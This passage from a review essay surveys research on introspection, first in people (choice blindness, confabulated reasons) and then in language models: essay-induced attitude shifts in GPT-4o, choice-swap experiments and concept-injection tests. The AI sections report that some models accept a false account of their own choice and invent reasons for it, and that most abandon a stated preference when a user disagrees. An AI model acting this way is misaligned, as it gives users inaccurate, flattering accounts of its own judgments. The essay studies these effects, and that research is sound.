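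Ericsson and Simon point to studies in which better questions led to better reports. In one, people stated the rule they were following each time they sorted a card, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also reexamined a 1931 problem-solving experiment by Norman Maier. Nisbett and Wilson had cited it because many people who solved the problem after a hint did not mention the hint. The people who left it out described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step did report the hint.

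These objections narrow the claim a good deal. People can often say what they were attending to, and stating a sorting rule is a real self-report, even if it is much easier than explaining why one likes someone. But Ericsson and Simon do not dispute the stocking result, and they agree that people who have no memory of a cause will infer one. These people don't seem to know they are inferring, so their explanations are hard to tell from real memories.

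### Explanations that must be false

The debate then stalled. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) attribute this to the lack of a good comparison. If researchers cannot establish which everyday explanations are genuine, they need explanations known to be false for comparison.

Studies of split-brain patients suggest that people can explain their choices without knowing the real reasons for them. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. After this surgery, each half sees only one side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right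 hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half had not seen the snow, so his explanation could not have been based on the real reason for choosing the shovel. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half houses an "interpreter", which makes sense of whatever the person does. However, there are few such patients, and their brains are unusual.

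Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick that can get false explanations from almost anyone. The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one they find more attractive. Behind each photograph, the experimenter has hidden a card showing the other face. The experimenter lowers both photographs face down onto the table and slides one card across. Usually it shows the face the participant chose, but on a few trials it is the hidden card, so the participant picks up the face they rejected. The experimenter then asks why they chose it.

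Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they mentioned in interviews afterwards. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. Politeness doesn't seem to explain it, because Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews had ruled out people just being afraid to say something odd was going on.

The explanations for swapped choices sounded normal. In the first study, raters who did not know which choices were swapped scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between real and swapped choices. In a later experiment with 80 participants, one person said a face they had rejected looked "very kind" and reminded them of a good friend. Another praised the woman's big eyes and shapely mouth. Johansson and colleagues compared 228 explanations of real choices from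 this experiment with 163 of swapped ones, using word counts and a statistical method that measures similarity of meaning, and found very few differences.

The experiment shows that people can explain a choice they never made without noticing anything wrong. They explain their real choices in similar words, but this doesn't show that they invent those reasons too, because in both cases the participant is holding a photograph and describing what is attractive about it. An accurate account of a real choice would also mention eyes and mouths. How many everyday explanations are invented in this way is still unknown.

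### Swapped opinions

Swapped faces are easy to miss because most people have no settled view of two strangers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried the same method with moral opinions in 2012. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a paper survey. When they turned the page, a concealed layer came away, leaving their ratings next to statements that meant the opposite. The experimenters then asked them to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which applies the method to language models and to people who rate AI-written text, reports that people notice 33–50% of swaps of moral opinions at once. That is well above the figure for faces, as one would expect if people know the opinions they care about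 better, but they still miss at least half of the swaps at first.

A swap can also change what people later prefer. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and others had participants choose between the same pairs of faces a second time, and they were more likely to choose a face if they had wrongly been told they chose it the first time. This avoids much of the trouble with the free-choice method, because the participants had originally chosen the other face. Some of the effect may arise because people are likely to miss swaps between faces that they like about equally, and they might change their minds about these pairs anyway. But the same group found a similar effect during a Swedish election campaign, when they altered voters' survey answers so that the total put the voters in the opposite political camp. As Wu notes, this shifted the voters' intentions.

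These changes could come from self-perception or, since participants had to defend the altered position, from self-persuasion. Strandberg and colleagues partly separated the two in 2018 by having some participants only confirm their altered political answers and others also give reasons for them. Both groups' attitudes shifted, and the shift was still present a week later, but it was considerably larger among those who gave reasons. A false belief about one's own answer therefore seems to be enough to shift an attitude, and arguing for that answer shifts it further.

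"Blindness" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Pupils widen when a person is surprised, and in 2025 Grassi and colleagues used pupil size to look for signs that people who reported nothing had detected the swap. Their evidence suggests that some of them had, at some level. If so, choice blindness is partly a failure to report, or to trust, a signal that something is wrong. That would be less damaging to the idea of introspection, but it would still be risky to rely on what people say.

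### Weighing nine attributes at once

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people do know how they choose. Each participant chose between two rental homes 100 times. A table described the homes by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. Morris and colleagues estimated the attribute weights that best explained each person's choices and compared them with the person's ratings. Plunkett and colleagues, who include Morris, later measured preferences in language models in much the same way.

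The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in the first group of participants and 0.86 in the second, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. In a third group, who chose between films and then had to watch a trailer for one of their choices, the average was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, so they could score perfectly just by naming it. When people who relied on a single attribute were excluded, the three groups' averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues had asked 147 decision researchers to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average of 0.32.

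People described their method less accurately. Many take shortcuts, such as choosing the home that is better on more attributes, regardless of how much better. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed each one all of a single participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they described that participant's weights. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. By Nisbett and Wilson's own criterion, this gap is evidence of awareness.

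The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues listed every relevant attribute in a table, and people expect all of those attributes to matter in a home. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that hardly anyone would think of as a reason. Someone could know precisely how much they care about kitchens without knowing that they tend to pick whichever home is on the right. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They had 100 choices from each person, so they could check each person's report against that person's own behavior, which Nisbett and Bellows could not do.

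The source of the participants' advantage is less clear. They may have had theories about themselves that observers lacked, such as "I'm the kind of person who would hate a small home". Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging. But they accept that they have not ruled it out. Participants may also have relied on memories of what they paid attention to. A person who remembers looking at the rent first every time can infer that rent mattered most, and the observers never saw where anyone looked. Ericsson and Simon's model would predict accurate reports in that case, even if people could not directly observe how they weighed each factor.

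### One faculty for all minds

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that even people's knowledge of their own thoughts is a kind of interpretation. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have a single faculty for understanding minds, which evolved to make sense of others, and that they know themselves by applying it to themselves. In his view, this faculty can draw only on sensory information, including sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and the words of inner speech. It has no direct access to judgments, intentions or decisions, so people have to infer their own.

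Carruthers's theory goes further than Bem's, because the evidence people interpret includes much that no observer could see. Someone comparing homes may hear themselves think "that kitchen is tiny" and feel slightly reluctant. The theory is therefore compatible with the results of Morris and colleagues, and with people usually knowing themselves better than observers do. It also explains why invented reasons feel the same as real ones, since people arrive at both by interpretation.

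Defenders of direct access reply that people sometimes interpret themselves but don't always have to. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that a separate mechanism detects a person's own beliefs and desires. They distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about its causes, and the evidence from Nisbett and Wilson mostly concerns causes. A person may know directly that they want a beer but be wrong about why. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allow that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Alvin Goldman likewise thinks people use both introspection and inference, and that they infer where introspection gives no answer.

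Carruthers objects that if people had two methods, they should be able to tell which one they were using. Brian Fiala and Nichols answer that they can to some extent, because people who confabulate typically express little confidence in what they say. The face experiment is some evidence against this, since raters found explanations of swapped choices no less certain than explanations of choices that weren't swapped. But the raters could judge only how certain people sounded, and the pupil measurements suggest that a person may register a problem without saying so.

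The view that people have direct access to their own minds is easier to defend for what they want than for why they want it. Choice blindness still poses a problem for this view, because people who can directly observe their preference for one face should notice when they are handed the other. A defender can reply that the preference was slight or had already faded. Both the direct-access view and the inference view can explain why people's reports about themselves are sometimes more accurate than an observer's and sometimes sincere but false, so none of these experiments decides between them.

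### When explanations are reliable

In practice, knowing when people's explanations are accurate matters more than knowing which theory is right. People are most accurate when they describe something they paid attention to, soon afterwards, in answer to a specific question. They are also more accurate when the real influence is something people would regard as a reason. For example, someone who says they dislike a stranger because the stranger hit them is almost certainly right.

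Nisbett and Wilson list the influences that people are likely to miss, including position, order, and contrast with whatever came just before. People also tend to overlook things that did not happen, such as a missing greeting, and cues they have few words for, such as posture and tone of voice. They expect large effects to have large causes, so insomniacs blame stress or anxiety and overlook an overheated bedroom. Over time, people forget the details and their explanations become more stereotyped.

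Training makes people's reports of how they decide more accurate, but not necessarily by improving their introspection. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say with some accuracy how much weight they give different indicators, but they may just be repeating the rules they learned. To test this, Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking them beforehand which weights they would use, or which weights a typical colleague uses, and checking whether their later reports were more accurate.

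In experiments by Morris and colleagues, participants' insight into their own choices also varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the many traits measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted who would do well.

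## Do models fit their stated preferences to what they appear to have done?

A chat assistant should find it easy to infer its views from its behavior, because its earlier replies normally stay in its context window word for word, giving it a more complete record of its recent conduct than any person has. Researchers can also easily falsify this record, which lets them adapt the essay-writing and choice-swapping experiments done on people. In several of these experiments, a model's stated views shift toward what it appears to have done. It is harder to establish whether they shift because the model draws a conclusion about itself from that behavior.

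### An essay about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write about Vladimir Putin. Its training data must have included a great deal about him, both favorable and unfavorable, so one would expect its opinion of him to be fairly moderate and hard to shift.

Their first study used 150 ChatGPT conversations. In 50, they asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words arguing that Putin is either a good or a bad leader. They said it could "freely choose" the side, but that they already had a few essays against him and needed more in his favor. In another 50, they said they already had a few in his favor and needed more against him. In the 50 control conversations, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

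Lehr and colleagues then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to give its "true perceptions" of Putin, not to base its answers on what it had just done. It rated him from 1 to 7 on how good a leader he is, how good he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been and how visionary he is. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so no rating could influence another.

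They combined the four ratings and put them on a scale where 0 is the average of all the conversations and 1 is one standard deviation. The average was +1.04 after an essay for Putin, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after an essay against him. The usual measure of such a gap, Cohen's *d*, divides it by the spread of scores within the two groups, which here was 0.547:

*d* = (1.035 − (−1.033)) / 0.547 ≈ 3.8

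This effect is enormous by the standards of psychology, but it is not really comparable to effects measured in people. In the 2024 replication with nearly 5,000 students, arguing for higher fees moved opinions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People in an experiment start with different opinions, which makes the spread large and *d* small, while fifty runs of one model on one prompt all start from the same place. A shift of one point gives a *d* of 0.5 if ratings typically vary by two points, and a *d* of 2 if they vary by half a point. The result does show that GPT-4o's rating depended heavily on the essay, despite instructions to ignore it.

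### Adding a choice

The shift could occur without any change in attitude, because 600 words in praise of Putin make further praise a more likely continuation. Lehr and colleagues called this a "context window effect" and argued that it should be equally strong whether GPT-4o chose its side or had no say. If the shift was larger after a free choice, they reasoned, something closer to the human effect must be involved.

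Lehr and colleagues tested this in a second study of 900 conversations, 150 for each of six conditions. Half of the conversations used the same wording as before. In the other half, they gave orders instead, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

| Standardized rating of Putin | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for him | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| After the control essay | −0.100 | 0.005 |
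| After an essay against him | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Shift from control, essay for him | +0.946 | +1.236 |
| Shift from control, essay against him | −0.813 | −1.086 |
| Gap between essays for and against (*d*) | 3.2 | 4.2 |

When each group is compared with its own control, which wrote about the normal distribution, the nominal choice increased the shift by 0.29 for favorable essays and by 0.27 for unfavorable ones. This comparison is better than a direct one between the choice and no-choice groups because ratings of Putin were slightly higher overall with the choice wording, even in the controls. In the direct comparison, that difference makes the effect look much weaker for essays against Putin (*d* = 0.25) than for essays in his favor (*d* = 0.98).

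Lehr and colleagues found no sign that the effect of choice arose because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice and was then more convinced by them. They had another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on qualities such as clarity and how favorable they were. Taking these ratings into account did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice, though Claude's four ratings may have missed whatever influenced GPT-4o.

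Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, reasoning that an effect of choice implies an agent that made the choice. They add that this analog is most likely a kind of mimicry and is no evidence of consciousness or free will. They also accept that carryover from the essay may explain part of the shift. Carryover could well explain most of the shift, since about three quarters of it occurred even when GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write.

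Their argument for the remaining quarter rules out only a simple form of carryover, in which the essay's tone alone affects the ratings. The phrases "freely choose" and "I insist" are also in the context window, and they can influence the ratings just as the essay does.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) made this objection in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a letter to the journal that published the study. They point out that the context window is part of how language models work, so everything a model does in a conversation is in some sense an effect of its context, whatever else explains it. Models also react strongly to small changes in wording and formatting that would mean nothing to a person, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the effect of choice is any different.

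Cummins and colleagues also reran the first study in three versions. In each, either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied one. One version used the ChatGPT website, another used direct access to the model, and the third put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with tags showing who had written what. In all three, the ratings shifted toward the essay's position, even when the user had supplied the essay. They concluded that dissonance plays no part in the effect, because a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's.

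This is good evidence against treating the first study as a case of dissonance, since GPT-4o had done nothing that it needed to reconcile with its opinion when it only read an essay. It is weaker evidence against the main claim, because Lehr and colleagues had already allowed for carryover and based their case on the effect of choice, which the letter did not test. An effect that appears with both kinds of essay could also be larger for one of them. People, too, can be persuaded both by essays they read and by essays they write.

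In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues rejected the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as human, since they had described the effect as mimicry from the start. They also presented new data that they believe invalidate the letter's evidence. If GPT-4o's ratings move equally far after an essay it chose to write and after the same essay from a user, carryover is enough to explain the first study. If they move further after its own essay, authorship matters, though this could still be because the model reads the tag that marks who wrote what.

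### Standing by an earlier answer

Models sometimes treat an answer differently depending on whose it is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this with factual questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, mostly using Google's Gemma 3 12B. A typical question was whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After the model answered, they gave it advice from a second, fictitious model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. They either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx", and Gemma then gave a final answer.

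The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was blank, it never abandoned a visible answer. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ideal reasoner's confidence would not have changed, because the answer gave the model no information it did not already have.

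Simple copying does not explain this. In another experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and the correct one only 8.8% of the time, so its answers clearly still depended on the question. This resembles Bem's condition that people rely on their behavior when their inner cues are weak. A model that can easily tell which number is even has little need to rely on its earlier answer, whereas its knowledge of a small town's latitude is much less reliable.

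Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the earlier answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma no longer tended to stick to that answer, changing it in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is some evidence against the claim that authorship makes no difference to a language model, although the experiment used another model and task.

But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original prompt had not said this about Gemma's own accuracy. Gemma may have disregarded the answer because it had reason to doubt it, rather than because the answer came from another model. Giving the same accuracy for both sources would settle this.

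If authorship does matter, there are at least two possible reasons. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model uses its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it. This would be self-inference about a belief, since the model would reason that it presumably had grounds for answering 16.8. A model may also have learned that speakers usually stand by their answers, and continue the conversation that way without inferring anything about its beliefs. Kumaran and colleagues also propose a drive for self-consistency, which is closer to the second explanation. In both cases the model only needs to know which answer is supposed to be its own, and it can get that from the prompt.

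The tendency also appeared in a larger Gemma model, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview. Showing GPT-4o its earlier answer made it much less likely to change that answer when the advice was blank, but had very little effect when the advice contradicted the answer. With blank advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when the answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible. With contrary advice, the rates were 87.9% and 83.8%.

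### What could explain the effect of choice

GPT-4o's opinion of Putin moved further after a nominal choice, and the four main explanations are dissonance, self-inference, imitation of human text and sensitivity to wording. The experiment by Lehr and colleagues makes some of these more plausible than others, but it can't establish which is correct.

Dissonance is the least convincing explanation. It requires an existing opinion that conflicts with the essay. If GPT-4o already thought poorly of Putin, writing an essay against him would give it nothing to reconcile, yet its ratings shifted by similar amounts in both directions. Dissonance could still explain this if GPT-4o's opinion was neutral and both essays conflicted with it a little, but the study included no measure of conflict or of anything that works like discomfort.

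Self-inference predicts this result, since Bem's theory treats an essay as better evidence of its writer's opinion when the writer chose freely to write it. A language model is also well placed to act as Bem's outside observer, because it predicts what the assistant would say next from the whole transcript. Researchers could test this explanation with Bem's own method, by showing the transcripts to a different model and asking it to guess the assistant's ratings. If its guesses were also more extreme after a free choice, GPT-4o could have produced its ratings without knowing anything an observer doesn't.

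Imitation is hard to distinguish from inferring an opinion from one's own behavior. In the text that models learn from, people who volunteer to defend a leader tend to go on praising him. A model that has learned this pattern will make much the same prediction as one that infers an opinion from the essay. A model may even learn to make that inference by imitating people. GPT-4o may also have learned the effect from psychology textbooks, which have long presented it as well established. GPT-4o showed an effect of choice that the largest experiment on people failed to find, which hints at this explanation.

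Sensitivity to wording is the simplest explanation, and the design does little to exclude it. Each condition had only one wording, and the prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice. The no-choice prompts used "must" and "insist", and each asked only for an essay arguing that Putin is a good leader or only for one arguing that he is a bad one. The choice prompts mentioned both possibilities and explained which essays were in short supply. Lehr and colleagues would need to test many phrasings of each prompt to show that choice itself made the difference. They could also insist on something irrelevant, such as the length of the essay, while letting the model choose which side to argue. If that reduced the shift too, the forceful tone would be responsible.

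Acting a certain way does not automatically change what a model says it likes. In one simulation by Matyas and colleagues, a free-choice experiment, Gemma 2 rated consumer products from 1 to 8. After choosing between two products it had rated similarly, the plain model raised its rating of the chosen one by only 0.20 points on average, which is within the range of chance. Versions scripted to follow a theory's steps raised it by between 1.18 and 1.55 points. People in Brehm's original experiment raised it by 0.86.

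The scripted versions gave Gemma 2 a good deal of guidance. The one based on Festinger's theory included a reminder that people typically rationalize what they have done rather than reverse it. The one based on Bem's theory included the question "What kind of person am I?", followed by questions about what kind of situation this was and what such a person would do in it. The larger shifts under these scripts show that Gemma 2 can follow a theory, but they give little reason to think it would rationalize unprompted.

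The plain version is more informative, although the model in it was playing a character with invented memories. Choosing an air fryer adds only a fact to the record, whereas GPT-4o's essay added 600 words of arguments, so GPT-4o's ratings may have changed through something like self-persuasion.

### Swapped choices

Swapping a model's choice avoids this difficulty because the false record doesn't have to contain arguments for the option the model rejected. Wu tried this on fifteen models, after running a similar experiment on people comparing AI-written answers. Such comparisons are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer.

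Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. On four of these trials, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They failed to notice 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), about the same share as in the experiment with photographs of faces. Many of their preferences were probably slight, since they agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, and coin flips would give 50%.

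One person had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The answer swapped in for it said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The person praised this second answer as "specific and accurate".

However, only 21% of the reasons given on swapped trials clearly drew on the swapped answer in this way. 34.5% fitted the person's real choice, even though it was no longer on the screen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Language models sorted the reasons, and Wu checked the results by hand. If the sorting is right, many people who missed the swap still remembered something true about their real choice, and their reasons were at least partly about it. That would have been hard to tell just from whether they noticed the swap.

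Wu tested the models on 200 pairs from the same source. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons. The next message calmly said it had chosen the other answer, with wording like "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that response stronger. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. All fifteen date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

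When models did accept the false account of their choice, their explanations could look very human. DeepSeek-V3 first preferred Response B because it moved toward practical steps, and called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for directly addressing the request and criticized B for a confusing tangent.

Each model had its choice and its reasons in the context window, whereas the people could no longer see what they had chosen, so this comparison doesn't show that most of these models know their own preferences better than people do. A person with a video of the card trick could also spot every swap, without any better insight into their taste in faces. To catch the swap, a model only has to read "Choice: B" and compare it with the claim that it preferred A. A different model, or anyone else with the transcript, could do this equally well,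 so catching the swap this way is self-inference.

Wu then had the models state their choice in the first message without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1 now accepted the false account in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. This is the paper's most striking result, but it is not typical, as acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, fell in one and stayed close to zero in six. Wu thinks models like DeepSeek-R1 had been checking the false account against their written reasons, while the six that did well without reasons went back to the two responses. A model that compares the responses again will usually prefer the same one and can reject the false account on that basis, which would be closer to self-simulation than to remembering a choice.

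DeepSeek-R1's earlier choice was still in the transcript, though, as a single letter, so a lack of information can't explain why it accepted the false account. It may have overlooked the letter or given it less weight than what the user said. It may also have been following instructions, since a model asked to explain why Response A is stronger can argue for A without taking any view on what it chose before.

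Another part of the experiment suggests that cooperation with the user strongly affects the preferences models state. Wu described each model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Most of these models had firmly corrected a false statement about what they preferred, but they dropped the preference when a user disagreed with it.

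Kumaran and colleagues found a similar weakness without any social pressure. If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule says the model's confidence should fall to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, contrary advice moved its confidence, on average, about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, a change that large would leave the model about 37% confident, and it would switch answers. Agreement from the adviser moved Gemma's confidence by roughly the right amount, so Gemma was not simply deferring to all advice.

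## Can a model tell what it intended from what is on the page?

A model can catch a swapped choice by rereading the transcript. To test whether models can do more than that, Lindsey used concept injection, which changes something inside the model without changing the text. He tested nine versions of Anthropic's Claude, all released in 2024 or 2025, and the best of them sometimes reported the change correctly. He also used the method to test whether a model can tell if it meant to say what it said, which is closer to the question of goals.

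### Planting a concept

A model's activations form a long list of numbers for each token, which the model updates layer by layer. Lindsey injects a concept such as bread in three steps:

1. He enters "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before the model replies.
2. He does the same for 100 other words and subtracts their average, which leaves the part of the pattern that is specific to bread.
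3. In a new conversation, he multiplies this difference by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at the same layer.

If *h* is the original list of activations, *v* the difference and α the strength, the new list is

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "bread" gives (2, 8, 0) and the average word gives (2, 5, 1). Then *v* is the difference, (0, 3, −1), and injecting it at strength 2 adds (0, 6, −2) to whatever the model was computing.

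In the new conversation, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers. A trial counts as a success only if the answer is coherent and names the right concept, and the model says it detects a thought before it first mentions that concept. Without the requirement about order, a model could pass by writing "bread" and then inferring the injection from its own words.

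Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. Their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%. The 20% is the best result from a search over many layers and strengths, so it is probably slightly too high.

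Lindsey tested some simpler explanations for these reports. An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes, so he injected the same concepts while asking 20 questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model didn't say yes any more often. Injecting a concept such as bread might also make a model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a way to do so. To test this, he changed the question so that a model that detected nothing had to talk about a concept of its own choice. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, even though it could have mentioned the injected concept without claiming to detect it.

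The ability depends heavily on how the model is asked. When it was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without an explanation of the experiment, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers looked like real detection. Models that had only been pretrained were no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there was none.

### Noticing something, or noticing bread

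To succeed in this experiment, a model must detect an injection and name the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that only detection involves introspection. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections (counting only coherent answers) and Llama 31.7%. Neither model raised a false alarm, though Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50. Correct naming was much rarer and did not exceed 13.9% at any layer.

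When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things unrelated to the concept the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had a vague sense of the injected concept, their wrong answers would probably be near misses, such as "flour" for bread.

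Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection as soon as Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected the injections about as often, but named the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in a later layer. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. It seems that the model registers early that something is off, and that the continuing injection then steers its words toward the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which people get a real signal that something has happened but make up the account of what it was.

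Even Qwen's detection of injected thoughts is less reliable than its lack of false alarms suggests. At many injection layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where Qwen said yes clearly more often to the question about itself. At one of these settings, Qwen still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Because Qwen said yes more often when asked whether it had received a thought, Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some introspection remains. But a good part of those yes answers must come from how the injection interacts with this kind of question.

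### Odd inside or odd on the page

Singh and colleagues doubt that even the detection is specifically about the model's inner state. In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that can only tell that something is unusual will get a perfect score for detecting altered activations.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it, but did not alter its activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detections with few false alarms, also frequently reported an injected thought in these trials. Singh and colleagues then asked the models to choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and no intervention. Llama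 performed near chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

This is a strong objection to the claim that these models can recognize tampering with their activations, but a weaker one to the claim that they can report an inner state. A prompt about being obsessed with bread presumably fills the model's activations with representations of bread, so a report of an unusual thought is right about the thought but wrong about its source. In the version with only two possible answers, "injected" was also the more accurate one. Singh and colleagues accept that monitoring one's states and knowing their source are different abilities. They conclude that the test can't establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

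Singh and colleagues also criticize experiments in which researchers derive a label for each text from a model's own activations and ask the model to predict it. In a study by Li Ji-An and others, the texts were short descriptions of everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. The model saw some of them with labels, then labeled new ones with accuracy well above chance. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers only on the numbers a model looks up for each word before it does any processing, and these matched or beat the model, so the task may not require a model to read its own activations. When they derived the labels from an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would have got by always giving the most common label.

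They found the same in a study where prompts contradicted what the models had learned, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to say which of three groups each conflict fell into, based on how strongly their activations favored either answer. They were right in 42–54% of cases, while classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right in 48–57%. In both studies, an observer with no access to the activations could do the task. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that concept injection does not have this particular weakness, because nothing in the text reveals the injection.

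### Could it just be uncertainty?

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that re-examines concept injection in open models, raises another possibility. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 when two tokens split it evenly. Adding a foreign pattern to a model's activations could make the model less certain about everything. A model that normally gives "no" a probability of 0.99 and "yes" 0.01 would then answer "yes" more often without having detected anything.

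The effect could be quite large. If the injection flattens the probabilities as much as tripling the sampling temperature would, the probability of "Yes" rises from 1% to about 18%, close to the rate Lindsey reports, and the entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.47 nats. The flattening would not explain how Opus then names the right concept, but the continuing injection could.

If extra uncertainty is the whole explanation, injection should also affect other questions with a firm "no". It did not affect Lindsey's 20 control questions. However, that comparison is only fair if the model is about equally sure of its "no" on the control and detection questions. If "yes" starts at 0.01% on a question about breathing underwater, the same flattening of the probabilities raises it to only about 4%, which a small experiment could miss. Lederman and Mahowald provide better evidence because they measured the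 probabilities directly. In the middle layers, injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" on the detection question to between 10 and 1,000 times its normal value, even in trials where the model answered "no". On their control questions, it lowered the ratio. Extra uncertainty should have raised both ratios, so it can't be the whole explanation for these two models.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

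Some evidence suggests that models detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked, the model denied that anything had happened. But the answers they read off from its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When they added accurate information to the prompt about how AI introspection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.2%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

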